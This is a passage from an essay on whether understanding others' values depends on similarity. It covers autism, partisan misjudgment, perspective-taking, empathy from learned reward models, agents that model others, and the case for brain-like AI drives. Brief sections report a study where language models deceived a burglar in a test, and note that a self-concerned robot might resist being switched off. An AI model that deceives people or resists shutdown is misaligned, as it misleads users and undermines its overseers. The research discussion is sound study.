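The main result did not replicate. Mixed chains passed on as much information as the others. The data favoured a model in which the type of chain made no difference, by about 8 to 1 for the fictional story and 125 to 1 for the factual one. Autistic chains again did about as well as non-autistic ones, apart from a slight, unpredicted tendency to lose details of the fictional story faster. *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment* also found no difference between autistic and non-autistic chains, in a task that depended mainly on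 visual and spatial information.

Rapport ratings did not follow similarity neatly either. On a scale up to 500, storytellers in non-autistic chains rated rapport about 36 points higher than those in mixed chains and 33 points higher than those in autistic chains, so autistic and mixed chains hardly differed. Listeners rated rapport about 20 points higher when they knew whether their partner was autistic.

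Crompton and colleagues suggest that greater variation in their participants' age, ethnicity and other characteristics may have hidden an effect of autism. The participants were also younger than in the first study, and younger autistic people may work harder to hide their autistic traits. Another likely reason for the different results is that the first study treated people in the same chain as independent, while the 2025 analysis accounted for their influence on one another. One bad retelling early in a chain lowers every later score in it, so with few chains a single poor storyteller can make the whole group look worse.

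The new result removes the clearest evidence that communication works among autistic people and among non-autistic people but fails between the two groups. It does not refute Milton, because retelling a story is not the same as working out what the storyteller wants. Nor does it explain away Sheppard's finding that non-autistic people have trouble reading autistic reactions.

### Political opponents and dehumanised groups

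Political opponents often share a language, a country and even a family, yet they misjudge each other. For *The Perception Gap* (2019), More in Common surveyed 2,100 Americans. Democrats and Republicans each thought that about 55 percent of the other side held views the survey counted as extreme, when the real figure was about 30 percent. People who followed the news most of the time were further off than those who followed it now and then. Information therefore helps only if it is representative. A person who learns about her opponents from reports of their worst behaviour may end up knowing less about most of them.

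Opponents misjudge each other's motives as well as their opinions. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (2014), Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges questioned Israelis, Palestinians, Democrats and Republicans. People in each group said their own side fought mainly out of love for its members and the other side mainly out of hatred. They would have come closer to their opponents' own account by assuming their opponents were like them. When the researchers offered Democrats and Republicans money for accurate answers, the difference shrank. Some could evidently give a fairer answer when they had a reason to, although others may only have stopped using the survey to express dislike.

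Dehumanisation, or seeing others as less than fully human, follows a similar pattern. In 2020, Samantha Moore-Berg and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans how human they considered the other party, and how human they thought the other party considered them. The two parties dehumanised each other about equally, but each believed the other dehumanised them about twice as much as it really did.

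Brain scans suggest that people do not always use their ability to think about other minds. In 2006, Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske showed ten volunteers photographs of people from various social groups. Part of the frontal cortex that is usually active when people think about minds responded to most of the groups, but not to homeless people or drug addicts. The sample was very small, and the lack of response does not prove that the volunteers would have misjudged what a homeless man wanted. Byrnes's example of the prison guard suggests that someone can dehumanise people and still understand what they want.

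According to *Visual processing and emotion perception from ingroup and outgroup facial expressions* (2025), people recognise emotion more accurately in members of their own group, even when researchers have divided people who share a culture and a language into groups on a trivial basis. These people have the same kind of mind and much the same experience, so they probably just pay closer attention to those they regard as their own.

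### Imagining someone's situation or asking about it

If people read each other by simulation, one might expect them to do better when they try harder to put themselves in the other person's place. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley described tests of understanding to 336 people and asked which volunteers would do better, those given no special instructions or those who tried to adopt the other person's perspective. About 68 percent chose the perspective-takers, and 16 percent chose the volunteers with no special instructions.

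In 25 experiments, researchers found no consistent sign that trying to take another person's perspective helped people read that person more accurately. Volunteers guessed emotions from faces, eyes and postures, told real smiles from fake ones and lies from the truth, and predicted which films, activities and jokes their partners would like. Those who tried to take the other person's perspective reported more effort and took longer, so they seem to have followed the instruction. They were sometimes more confident, but if anything slightly less accurate. In a final experiment, people became more accurate when they learned the other person's views in conversation, but not when they only imagined those views.

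Taking another's perspective made people less egocentric, meaning they relied less on their own views, but Eyal and colleagues point out that this is not the same as being more accurate. Suppose a woman predicts her husband's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, and her own answers match his on 80. If she gives her own answers, she gets 80 right. If she tries to be less egocentric and changes 20 of them at random, she can expect to make 16 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right, which leaves her with 68. If she asks him about 20 of the questions instead, she can expect to fix 4 wrong answers and score 84.

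With a political opponent who agrees with her on only 20 of the questions, the same random changes would raise her score from 20 to 32, even though she had learned nothing about him. Many earlier studies chose pairs of people known to disagree, such as buyers and sellers, so a drop in projection could have looked like a gain in insight. In an older study of married couples, by contrast, spouses would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had projected their own completely.

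Imagining the other side's view can also make a conflict worse. In negotiation experiments that Eyal and colleagues describe, people who took their opponents' perspective overestimated how selfish those opponents would be. In *Be Mindwise*, Epley argues that taking the other side's perspective can push opposing sides further apart, and that they do better to ask and listen. A later review, *Through a looking glass, darkly*, also recommends asking as the most widely effective way to understand others more accurately, and adds that people can seldom tell whether their method works.

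A defender of simulation could reply that people simulate automatically, so the volunteers without instructions were doing it too. The experiments would then show only that extra effort adds nothing, and simulation could still play a part in ordinary understanding. This is a fair reply, but it leaves simulation with a limited role, because simulating another person cannot supply facts about him that the simulator lacks.

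Asking also has limits. If the smoker's colleague asks whether he wants to quit, she still needs a normative assumption before she can believe his answer. Conversation gives her more evidence, and the two of them already share a great deal that can help her interpret it.

### Differences of machinery and of experience

These failures could mean that people need to be similar to understand each other. They could also mean that understanding comes from information, and that similarity leads people to project their own views onto others. The second explanation fits more of the evidence. Contact between cultures reduces the in-group advantage, minorities read majorities better than the reverse, and talking with people helps in cases where imagining their perspective does not. In Miller's study, adults also differed more across cultures than children did, and the adults had spent longer in their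 own cultures.

But similarity can be useful because it provides information. A woman who resembles her husband can infer a good deal about him from what she knows of herself, without asking him. The partisans who thought their opponents acted out of hatred would have understood them better if they had projected more of their own motives onto them. The experiments on movement also suggest that people predict actions better when they would move in the same way. But everyone has a lifetime's experience of their own movements, so even these experiments do not fully separate the effect of similarity from the effect of experience.

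Separating the effects of mental machinery from those of experience would require people who differ in only one of them. Culture mostly varies experience, since Himba herders and visitors to a Boston museum have the same basic drives and emotions. Autism may involve differences in machinery, but autistic people also have different experiences, partly because of how others treat them. *Social self-efficacy and mental well-being in autistic adults* describes the double empathy problem largely as a mismatch in experiences, culture and social norms. On that account, an observer could in principle learn to read autistic people by spending time with them.

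Most of these studies also measure something simpler than values. A volunteer can correctly label a face as sad without knowing what the person wants, or repeat a story accurately without knowing why the speaker told it. The tests of partners' preferences come closer to measuring values, but they compare predictions with stated likes and dislikes, which may differ from what a person would endorse on reflection.

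Everyone who judged others' feelings in these experiments was also human. The Dutch volunteers who recognised Chinese expressions and the partisans who mistook love for hatred all knew such emotions from their own lives, so neither the volunteers' success nor the partisans' mistakes show how well a mind without those emotions would do. People who lack a particular human capacity, such as those who cannot feel pain, provide a more direct test.

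## Using one's own reward system to model what others want

People often wince when they see someone punched in the stomach. One explanation is that a person's brain learns to predict her own pain, and that these predictions also respond, more weakly, to other people's pain. If so, the system that registers what is good or bad for her could also help her judge what is good or bad for others. Neuroscientists have looked for signs of this in brain scans, and engineers have built artificial agents that work in roughly this way.

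### From one's own pain to another person's

An animal or program that learns from rewards cannot try out every situation before deciding what to do, so it needs a reward model, which uses the learner's picture of the world to estimate how good or bad a situation will be.

Suppose a boy's picture of the world includes two features, "a punch" and "contact with my own stomach". He has taken several punches, each worth −10 to him, and both features were present every time. A simple learning rule that starts from zero will assign −5 to each feature. When he sees his brother take a punch, only the first feature is present, so his reward model predicts −5 and he winces. Other circuits in his brain can then react to that prediction.

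Steven Byrnes gives an account of this kind in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022). He divides the brain into a learned part and an innate part. The learned part, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts with random connections and builds up everything a person knows. The innate part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, where genes lay down specific circuits. For example, one group of neurons in the hypothalamus responds to a shortage of food by producing hunger, making food rewarding and slowing growth.

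The innate circuits often have to react to things that only the learned part represents. Suppose an acquaintance, Rita, makes a political remark that implies Byrnes is stupid. He thinks that people have an innate drive to be liked and admired, so her remark should trigger it. But his genes cannot specify which neurons will represent Rita or her opinions, because those neurons acquired their meaning during his lifetime. The brain has to connect learned concepts to innate reactions, which Byrnes calls a symbol-grounding problem. If the brain learns this connection, it needs some signal to learn from, and that signal also has to be explained.

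The brainstem can supply that signal for spiders. It contains crude detectors for skittering things, and predictors in the learned part of the brain pick up which concepts tend to accompany the resulting alarm. That is why people also become nervous when a friend mentions a spider behind them. Another person's embarrassment is harder to detect because no simple pattern of shapes and movements corresponds to it.

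Byrnes's solution is the "transient empathetic simulation". When he sees a man get punched, a predictor trained on sensations from his own stomach sends a weak signal to cringe. His innate circuits cannot interpret the concept of another person's pain, but they can respond to this signal. The simulation lasts a fraction of a second and is as involuntary as recognising a chair. Ordinary empathy is slower and often deliberate. In Byrnes's model, it occurs when the prediction is strong and lasting enough for the observer's feelings to start matching the other person's.

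### Compassion and spite

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes that a single innate circuit produces both compassion and spite, so another person's pain need not evoke sympathy. The circuit's response depends on how pleased or displeased the other person seems, whether the observer sees them as a friend or an enemy, and how important the encounter feels. Byrnes still describes the account as a sketch in a version he posted as a preprint under the same title in May 2026.

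For a simplified example, suppose the circuit multiplies these three quantities. The smoker has gone three days without a cigarette and seems miserable, which counts as −4. A colleague who likes him (+1) finds the thought of his misery unpleasant (−4) and wants to help. A rival who dislikes him (−1) finds it pleasant (+4), which is schadenfreude. If the smoker were their boss and the encounter felt twice as important, the results would be −8 and +8.

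Byrnes first used envy as his main example, describing a circuit that punishes an unhappy person for noticing that someone else is happy. He now doubts that envy is a specifically social instinct. A child who sees another child's juice box may simply be frustrated that he has no juice, and an empty shelf in a shop could frustrate him the same way.

Schadenfreude seems to depend more directly on how the other person feels. One reader suggested that people react more to others' social behaviour than to their inner states. Byrnes replied that he would be pleased if Alice stole his kettle and burned her fingers on it, even if she were alone at the time and he never saw her again.

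The smoker's friend and rival both know that he is miserable, but they react in opposite ways. Byrnes's mechanism therefore explains why people care about others' feelings better than it explains how they know about them. In his example of Zoe, a stressed boss, the learned part of an employee's brain already associates Zoe with stress before the innate part receives any signal. The simulation translates that association into a form that the innate part can use.

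The translation also covers only feelings. According to Byrnes, the innate part has signals for states such as pain and arousal but none for saxophones, so it cannot react directly to Zoe looking at one. A wish to quit smoking is more like the saxophone case than like pain, so the learned part of the brain would have to infer it, using whatever assumptions about people it has acquired.

Byrnes is confident that the innate detectors and the learned predictors exist, and fairly confident about the simulations. He describes the circuit for compassion and spite as speculative, and he does not know which neurons would carry the friend-or-enemy signal.

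### Whether empathy arises by default

Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that empathy did not have to evolve as a separate ability. A brain that learns useful general concepts will represent "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in similar ways. Keeping a separate set of concepts for oneself would take about twice as much storage and experience. A reward model that learns from one's own pain should therefore respond to other people's pain as well, even in an agent whose rewards are entirely selfish. Evolution could then strengthen this response towards one's children and weaken it towards rivals.

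If Millidge is right, nearly all mammals should have some empathy, and they should feel more of it for those who resemble them. People do empathise more with closely related species and with members of their own group, although familiarity or closer attention could explain the group effect. Millidge also suggests that an AI with a learned reward model could develop some empathy for humans, provided it represented human states much as it represented its own.

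In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes objects that a learning brain would soon correct this response. When the boy sees his brother take a punch, he expects −5, but nothing happens to his own stomach. If each such error halves the weight on "a punch", three errors reduce it from −5 to about −0.6. After the boy had taken many punches and watched his brother take many, the whole −10 would move to "contact with my own stomach", and he would stop wincing for his brother.

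Byrnes compares this to telling tofu from feta. They look alike, so a child who likes tofu might be pleased to see feta for the first time. But after one bite, the child forms a separate opinion of feta, and his liking for tofu no longer affects it. Byrnes thinks eating tofu and watching a friend eat it are at least as easy to tell apart. Both thoughts involve the concept of tofu, but this overlap does not make the friend's meal rewarding to the observer.

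Millidge replied that people often do become less sensitive to others' pain and pleasure as they see more of them, as one would expect if the brain were correcting these errors. He suggested that where empathy persists, another part of the brain might respond to the signal with a real reward or punishment, depending on whether the other person is a friend.

Byrnes thinks the brain avoids the correction by switching off the relevant learning. In his account, innate detectors respond to faces, voices and other signs of people by briefly turning attention away from the observer's own body, and the predictors that learn from bodily feelings stop updating. The boy's −5 stays the same because his brain doesn't use his brother's punch to correct it.

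In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes adds the requirement that the thought of a nearby spider, not just the sight of it, be able to trigger a real punishment. Otherwise, someone who saw a spider would soon learn to solve the problem by shutting his eyes, even though he would be no safer. Likewise, the thought of a friend's suffering can be unpleasant when the friend is far away.

One reader suggested that no special mechanism is needed to explain concern for others when their welfare predicts one's own. A small child does better when his parents are well, so he has a selfish reason to like seeing them happy. Byrnes answered that children also learn not to drive cars, but start driving as soon as they are old enough. He sees no reason why concern for others would outlast its usefulness when so many other childhood habits do not.

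Byrnes's objection is convincing for a brain that keeps learning throughout life, and Millidge partly accepts it by adding, in reply, a mechanism that issues rewards. The objection would be weaker for a program whose reward model stopped learning after training. Such a program might keep any response to others it still had when training ended, but it could have lost that response earlier if its training included many examples of other agents' rewards.

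### Evidence from brains and animals

The best-known evidence for a shared response to one's own pain and another person's comes from Tania Singer and colleagues (2004), in *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain*. They scanned the brains of 16 women while either the woman or her partner, who sat beside the scanner, received painful shocks to the hand. Parts of the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which are involved in how unpleasant pain feels, responded in both cases. Areas that register physical sensation responded only to the woman's own pain. Women who scored higher on empathy questionnaires tended to respond more strongly to their partner's pain.

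In a second study, in 2006, Singer and colleagues had volunteers play a money game with two actors, one of whom played unfairly. The volunteers then saw each actor receive shocks. In men, pain-related brain areas responded less to the unfair player's pain than to the fair player's, and an area associated with reward became more active, especially in those who said they wanted revenge. The men's responses fit Byrnes's friend-or-enemy signal, but the women did not respond this way.

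Researchers have found a similar overlap for pleasant events and call it vicarious reward. In *A key role for similarity in vicarious reward* (2009), Dean Mobbs and colleagues had volunteers watch a likeable and an unlikeable contestant play a game for money. The volunteers' ventral striatum, which also responds when people win money themselves, responded more when the likeable contestant won.

Neuroscientists disagree about whether this overlap means the brain uses the same process for oneself and others. A scanner measures changes in blood flow in small blocks of tissue, each containing many neurons. Two separate groups of neurons in the same block could look like a single group that responds to both kinds of pain. The insula and the cingulate cortex also respond to many things besides pain, so their activity might partly reflect that something important is happening.

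Anjali Krishnan and colleagues addressed this problem in 2016 by comparing patterns of activity across the brain. They identified one pattern that tracked volunteers' own pain from heat and another that tracked their responses to photographs of injured hands and feet. Neither pattern predicted the other kind of response. This is evidence against a single shared process, although heat and photographs differ in more ways than whose pain is involved.

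A 2015 experiment by Markus Rütgen and colleagues supports the other side. Volunteers who took a placebo they believed was a painkiller reported less pain from shocks and rated another person's pain as less severe. A drug that blocks the brain's opioid receptors removed the effect on empathy. If the two responses were completely separate, it would be harder to explain why a treatment for one's own pain also affected the response to someone else's.

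Byrnes's and Millidge's arguments require only a partial overlap, so neither result refutes them. The two disagree about mirror neurons, cells that respond both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. Millidge expects any brain that learns general concepts of actions to develop such cells. Byrnes considers much of the research on them unreliable and avoids the term "mirror neurons".

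The evidence from animals is also open to different explanations. Millidge cites experiments in which rats gave up food when pulling the lever for it would also shock another rat. Byrnes cites work showing that rats free others from restraints, but only when they feel friendly towards them. He points out that these rats need not be simulating anyone's feelings. A happy rat might squeak in a particular way, and other rats might innately like the sound.

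### Agents that model others on themselves

An engineer who builds an agent can specify exactly which parts of itself it uses to interpret others. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) introduced Self Other-Modeling, a method in which an agent infers another player's goal from what its own goal would be if it had acted as that player did. Each agent has a neural network that takes in a situation and a goal and produces an action. To interpret another player, the agent runs the same network from that player's position and adjusts the goal until the network favours the action it has just observed.

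In one game, two agents collected coins of three colours on a small grid. Each agent had its own colour and could not see its partner's. Both gained reward for coins of either agent's colour and lost reward for coins of the third. The researchers compared their method, Self Other-Modeling, with agents that had no model of the partner and with two kinds of agent that learned to predict the partner's moves. Only the Self Other-Modeling agents learned to collect more coins of the partner's colour than of the third colour. The move-predicting agents guessed the partner's next move about half the time but did not use this to work out its colour, which is a small example of how predicting what someone will do differs from knowing what they want.

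In a competitive game where two agents needed some of the same scarce ingredients, agents using the method beat the alternatives about 75 to 80 percent of the time. The method's advantage was smaller in a third game, where one agent had to stand on a switch to hold a door open for the other. An agent had to learn to head for doors itself before it could interpret a partner doing so. Across the three games, the agents correctly inferred the other agent's goal in roughly 60 to 80 percent of episodes. Researchers still cite the method, for example in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

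These agents allow for the possibility that others may want different things. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, each agent uses its own planner as a model of the other's and infers only the other's reward function. This worked because all the agents had learned in the same way, so their planners were nearly alike. The possible goals also came from a short list, such as three colours or five doors. Raileanu and colleagues leave for later work the case of players who differ from the agent in more than their goals.

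Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, made the stronger assumption that others share the agent's rewards. Their robot learns how good each situation is for itself, then imagines trading places with another agent and estimates the value of the new position by its own standards. It chooses actions by a weighted average:

combined value = β × value to itself + (1 − β) × its estimate of the value to the other

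Here β measures how selfish the robot is. Suppose a direct route is worth 10 to the robot but −6 to a cat in its way, while a detour is worth 8 to the robot and 0 to the cat. A completely selfish robot (β = 1) takes the direct route. With β at 0.5, the direct route scores 2 and the detour scores 4, so the robot takes the detour.

In the first experiment, a robot shared a grid with a cat, and each could harm the other in a collision. The robot earned one point for every step it survived. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They learned more slowly and survived for less time on average, partly because harming the cat removed the only danger on the grid. They still eventually learned to survive without harming it. A conventional robot with a penalty of 100 points for harming the cat also learned to avoid it, but its programmers had to specify that harm in advance.

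In the second experiment, a robot and a simulated human collected batteries. The first battery was worth 1 point to whoever picked it up, the second 0.9, and so on. The most selfish robot hoarded them, while a robot with β = 0.25 ended up with fewer than the human. The division was most equal when β was 0.5.

These experiments show that imagined rewards can make a robot more considerate, but not that the robot can discover what others want. The cat and the human moved at random, so their behaviour revealed no preferences. Bussmann and colleagues decided that the cat would dislike harm and that the human would value batteries as the robot did. They also programmed the swap of positions by hand, and gave the robot the cat's location even when the cat was out of view.

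In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Marc Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) tried a related idea on language models. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they concerned the model or someone else, then trained the model to make its internal activity on the two prompts more similar. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes describes Carauleanu's view of empathy as similar to Millidge's.

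In the main test, a burglar wanted to steal the more valuable of two objects and asked the model which room to enter. The model had a reason to protect that object, and the researchers counted sending him to the wrong room as deception. Before the extra training, a model with 7 billion parameters deceived him 73.6 percent of the time, and two larger models always did. Afterwards, the rate was 17.2 percent for the smallest model and 9.3 and 2.7 percent for the other two.

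This is a large change, but it does not show that the models cared about the burglar. After this training, a model that would itself go to the room with the valuable object may give the same answer when the question is about him. In this test, that answer is also honest. If he had wanted the cheaper object, a model that answered as if the question were about itself could have given him bad advice.

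### When the other person's tastes differ

Suppose a woman wants to bring a colleague some sweets. Chocolate is worth 3 to her and liquorice is worth 1, but he has the opposite tastes. If she imagines herself in his place, she brings chocolate, expecting it to be worth 3 to him, but it is worth only 1.

To correct this mistake, she has to allow that he may differ from her. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that he shares her tastes and a 10 percent chance that he has the opposite ones. She also assumes that he is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 (here β measures consistency, not selfishness), so he would take the sweet he prefers about 88 percent of the time. She sees him choose the liquorice over the other sweet.

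| Times she has seen him take liquorice | Chance that he prefers it | Expected worth of chocolate to him | Expected worth of liquorice to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 45% | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 86% | 1.3 | 2.7 |

She would still bring chocolate after seeing one choice, but would bring liquorice after two. This correction relies on a normative assumption about how he chooses. If she thought instead that he was polite and would always leave the chocolate for her, she would expect him to take the liquorice whichever he preferred, and her estimate would stay at 10 percent however often she saw him take it.

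Senadeera, George and colleagues (2023), in *EMOTE*, built an agent that makes this kind of correction. They point out that someone who hates liquorice can understand another person's pleasure in it by imagining that it is chocolate. The agent uses a neural network to alter the scene the other agent faces, then evaluates the altered scene by its own standards. If the agent likes green pellets and the other goes for red ones, the network can learn to swap the colours. Training rewards the network for altered scenes in which the agent would have acted as the other did, and penalises unnecessary changes.

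Senadeera and colleagues tested the method in small grid games. In some of them, the other agent was stuck behind a door that the learning agent could open, though doing so left it worse off. They report that the method gave more stable estimates of the other agent's values across different layouts. People can also inspect the altered scenes to see which objects the agent treats as equivalent.

The method still requires the learner to value something the way the other agent values red pellets. A colleague who has never craved anything would have no equivalent for the smoker's craving. The method also assumes that both agents value equivalent things equally. If the man only mildly enjoyed his liquorice, a woman who imagined it as her favourite chocolate would overestimate how much he wanted it. Like the Boltzmann model, the method would also treat the smoker's regular lapses as something he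 wanted.

Bussmann and colleagues suggest other ways to correct a robot's mistakes. Programmers could label rewards by type, so that the robot projected only the widely shared ones onto others. Physical harm is bad for almost any creature with a body, so the robot could reasonably assume that others dislike it too. But tastes in food vary, and a robot that benefits from charging at a wall socket should not assume that charging would benefit a cat. The other agent could also signal when something had gone badly for it, although the robot would have to know what counted as a signal.

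Even an observer who reads someone's feelings correctly can be wrong about his values. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes notes that sympathy can lead people to relieve someone's distress now in ways that leave him worse off later, or to act against his stated wishes. For example, a smoker who wants to quit is miserable on his third day without cigarettes. A colleague who feels this with him might offer him one, which would make him feel better but go against his wish to quit.

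## The argument that an AI needs brain-like motivation

A colleague who offers the miserable smoker a cigarette shares his feelings and still gets his values wrong. The argument from motivation allows for mistakes like hers. It claims that someone with no feelings at all would do much worse, because she would not understand what misery or craving was. The argument has three steps:

1. Human values grow out of evolved drives and emotions, such as hunger, fear and attachment to one's children.
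2. Nobody can grasp the content of those values without something that works in the same way.
3. An AI that learns human values must therefore have this motivational machinery or contain a model of it.

Having human-like drives and emotions is very different from having a model of them. A doctor who has never smoked can still predict when a patient who is quitting will be most tempted, using a chart of how cravings rise and fade. If a model like this is enough for learning human values, the argument requires little of an AI, since any program that predicts people well probably has to represent their drives somehow. The argument restricts which minds could learn human values only if the learner must have drives and emotions of its own.

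### Mammalian values as a starting point

*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) divides human values into three parts: drives that people share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of culture. The smoker wants to quit partly out of fear and love for his children, which would belong to the first part. He needs human cognition to worry about a disease he might get in thirty years, and his culture affects whether he feels ashamed of smoking in front of the children.

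For the mammalian part, Sarma and Hay rely on Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems, which are seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. These systems depend mainly on brain regions below the cortex. Panksepp and his colleagues found, for example, that rats that had lost their cortex soon after birth still play-fought. Other researchers, including Lisa Feldman Barrett, doubt that each emotion has its own circuit. But the first step of the argument doesn't depend on Panksepp's list, because it requires only that evolved drives of some kind underlie much of what people care about, which few people would deny.

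Sarma and Hay propose to give an AI this knowledge as a prior, meaning the assumptions it has before it observes anyone. They describe a household robot that works out that the family cat is nutritious, doesn't realise that the family loves it, and serves it for dinner. Suppose the robot is working out whether the family keeps the cat for company or for meat. It sees them do things like stroke the cat and take it to the vet, and each observation is three times as likely if they keep it for company. A robot that starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely needs five such observations to be 99 percent sure that the cat is kept for company, while one that starts at 95 percent because it already knows how mammals form attachments needs only two.

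A prior can also mislead. Sarma and Hay note that some farm animals are both companions and food. If the better-informed robot moved to a farm where the family kept lambs for meat, and started with the same 95 percent confidence that they were pets, it would need seven equally strong observations to become 99 percent sure they were not.

The robot can use this prior without loving the cat, because a programmer could take the information from a textbook on animal behaviour. Sarma and Hay suggest that building an AI with important similarities to the human mind may be useful, "perhaps even necessary". But their main argument, that a better prior lets an AI learn from fewer examples, does not show that the similarities are necessary.

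They are also unclear about whose drives they mean. In some passages the seven systems describe what an AI should expect people to want, and in others they describe the AI's own initial goals. The difference matters a great deal for a system like rage, because a robot is better prepared to live with people if it expects them to get angry, but more dangerous if it gets angry itself.

Sarma and Hay also hope that tracing values back to shared drives will help resolve conflicts. If one friend wants Indian food because she likes spice and another wants Italian because he likes noodles, a Thai restaurant will suit them both. But a shared drive can also cause conflict, as when two small children quarrel because each wants all of their mother's attention.

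### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argue for giving machines feelings of their own. Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and so on within the limits it needs to survive. In their view, an animal senses how well this is going through its feelings, and things matter to the animal because they can help or harm it. A conventional robot has little at stake. Man and Damasio propose robots made of soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors, which would have to look after themselves. They think such a robot might develop something like feelings, and that what it learned about the world would mean something to it because of the consequences for its body.

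A robot that cared only about its own body would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, so vulnerability alone would not make it considerate. Man and Damasio also want the robot to feel empathy. Leonardo Christov-Moore, Man, Damasio and colleagues develop this idea in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023). They argue that work on artificial empathy has focused on recognising feelings and responding appropriately, and has neglected affect. They fear this will produce machines that behave like sociopaths, and think preventing it requires machines that are vulnerable themselves.

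This argument is about whether a machine would care about people's feelings. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that a machine could read those feelings without sharing them, since they compare such machines to sociopaths. A vulnerable body would also give a robot only a few of the experiences that people have. It might learn what it is like to run low on power or tear its skin, but it would have no experience of nicotine, like a doctor who treats smokers but has never smoked.

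### What Byrnes thinks the drives are for

Steven Byrnes wants engineers to study human social drives and install edited versions of them in future AIs that work like brains. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, he calls this the "social-instinct" approach and contrasts it with directly specifying what an AI should try to do. He does not think a good upbringing could replace the drives. Some people who have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving families were badly injured, because these animals do not respond to an upbringing as human children do. He is more sympathetic to a 2017 proposal by Jilk and colleagues to raise an AI in a human family only after installing human-like social drives.

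Byrnes thinks an AI would need these drives to care about people, but not to understand them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he imagines that researchers have built a powerful brain-like AI that is indifferent to human welfare and lies and cheats whenever this is useful. It presumably understands people well enough to deceive them. To install kinder drives, the programmers would have to find the AI's concepts of human emotions and connect them to its rewards. The AI could form these concepts by having similar emotions itself, or by watching a great deal of video, since the concepts help to predict what people do. In the second case, the programmers could then look for the concepts and label them.

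Byrnes currently leans towards the second method. He is less sure whether the AI would need its own emotions to develop one motive he hopes to produce, a pride in honesty that grows out of a dislike of being confused. This doubt is also about what the AI would care about, not what it could know.

He would give the AI two main drives. One would reward it when people seemed happy, and the other when people it admired thought well of it. He thinks the first would be dangerous by itself, because it might lead an AI to strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. He hopes the second would lead it to take pride in respecting people's wishes.

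A drive such as sympathy can make someone worse at understanding others. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes points out that a friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, so sympathy gives people a reason to look away or persuade themselves that the friend is fine. For example, a colleague who can't bear a smoker's misery may decide that he is coping well, while a colleague who feels nothing has no such reason to deceive herself.

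An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes Byrnes's theory as "far from validated in its details" but cites some support for it from a 2023 study of the mouse brain, which found a disproportionate share of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had put many specific goals in those regions and left the cortex to learn the rest. The essay adds that the theory has little to offer AI safety if language models can become generally intelligent without a brain-like design.

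*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* suggests instead that a mind that constantly simulates other people will have a weak drive to do what they want, since people often enjoy pleasing strangers. If so, an AI that learned to simulate human preferences would already be part of the way to caring about them. But people may enjoy pleasing strangers because of a separate drive, and some people seem to understand others without caring much about them.

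### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse. If caring about others were necessary for understanding them, people with psychopathy should have trouble understanding others.

In 1996, James Blair and colleagues gave 25 psychopathic prisoners and 25 other prisoners stories in which characters bluffed, told white lies or said things they did not mean. The psychopathic prisoners explained the characters' remarks as well as the others did. In 2003, Rebecca Richell and colleagues asked 19 psychopathic and 18 other men to judge what people were thinking or feeling from photographs of their eyes, and again found no difference between the groups.

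Results for emotional expressions are less consistent. Amy Dawel and colleagues combined 26 studies in 2012 and found that psychopathic people were somewhat worse at recognising several emotions from faces and voices. A 2018 study by Sally Olderbak and colleagues attributed psychopathic men's deficits to lower general mental ability instead. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, cites that study and points out that psychopathic people also have trouble paying attention, controlling their impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. Any of these could lower someone's score on a test of reading other people.

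Psychopathic people may also use their understanding of others less often. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men as they watched films of hands touching each other in loving, painful or rejecting ways. Brain areas involved in the men's own actions and feelings responded less in the offenders. When the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of this difference disappeared. In 2018, Lindsey Drayton and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave 106 male prisoners a task about what another person could see. The more psychopathic prisoners could take the other person's point of view when they had to, but were less likely to do it automatically.

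A person can know a lot about others' feelings while caring very little about them. This counts against the view that understanding reliably produces concern, although a weak drive to please others might still exist and be outweighed by stronger ones. It is a weaker objection to the argument from motivation. Psychopathic people lack much of the usual concern for others, but they still get hungry, angry and bored, and they want money and admiration. They can use these experiences to work out what other people want, and like everyone else they have spent their lives hearing people talk about their feelings.

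### People who cannot feel pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain, so they have to judge other people's pain without having felt any themselves. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer tested 12 of them. When the researchers described painful events in words, the patients' ratings of how much each would hurt were similar to other people's. The patients were also about as likely as others to see pain in a face.

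Patients who could not feel pain had more trouble judging it from film clips of injuries in which they could not see or hear the victim's reaction. Their ratings were lower than other people's and varied more. Patients who scored higher on a measure of emotional empathy tended to judge the pain as more severe, but the researchers found no such relationship in people who could feel pain.

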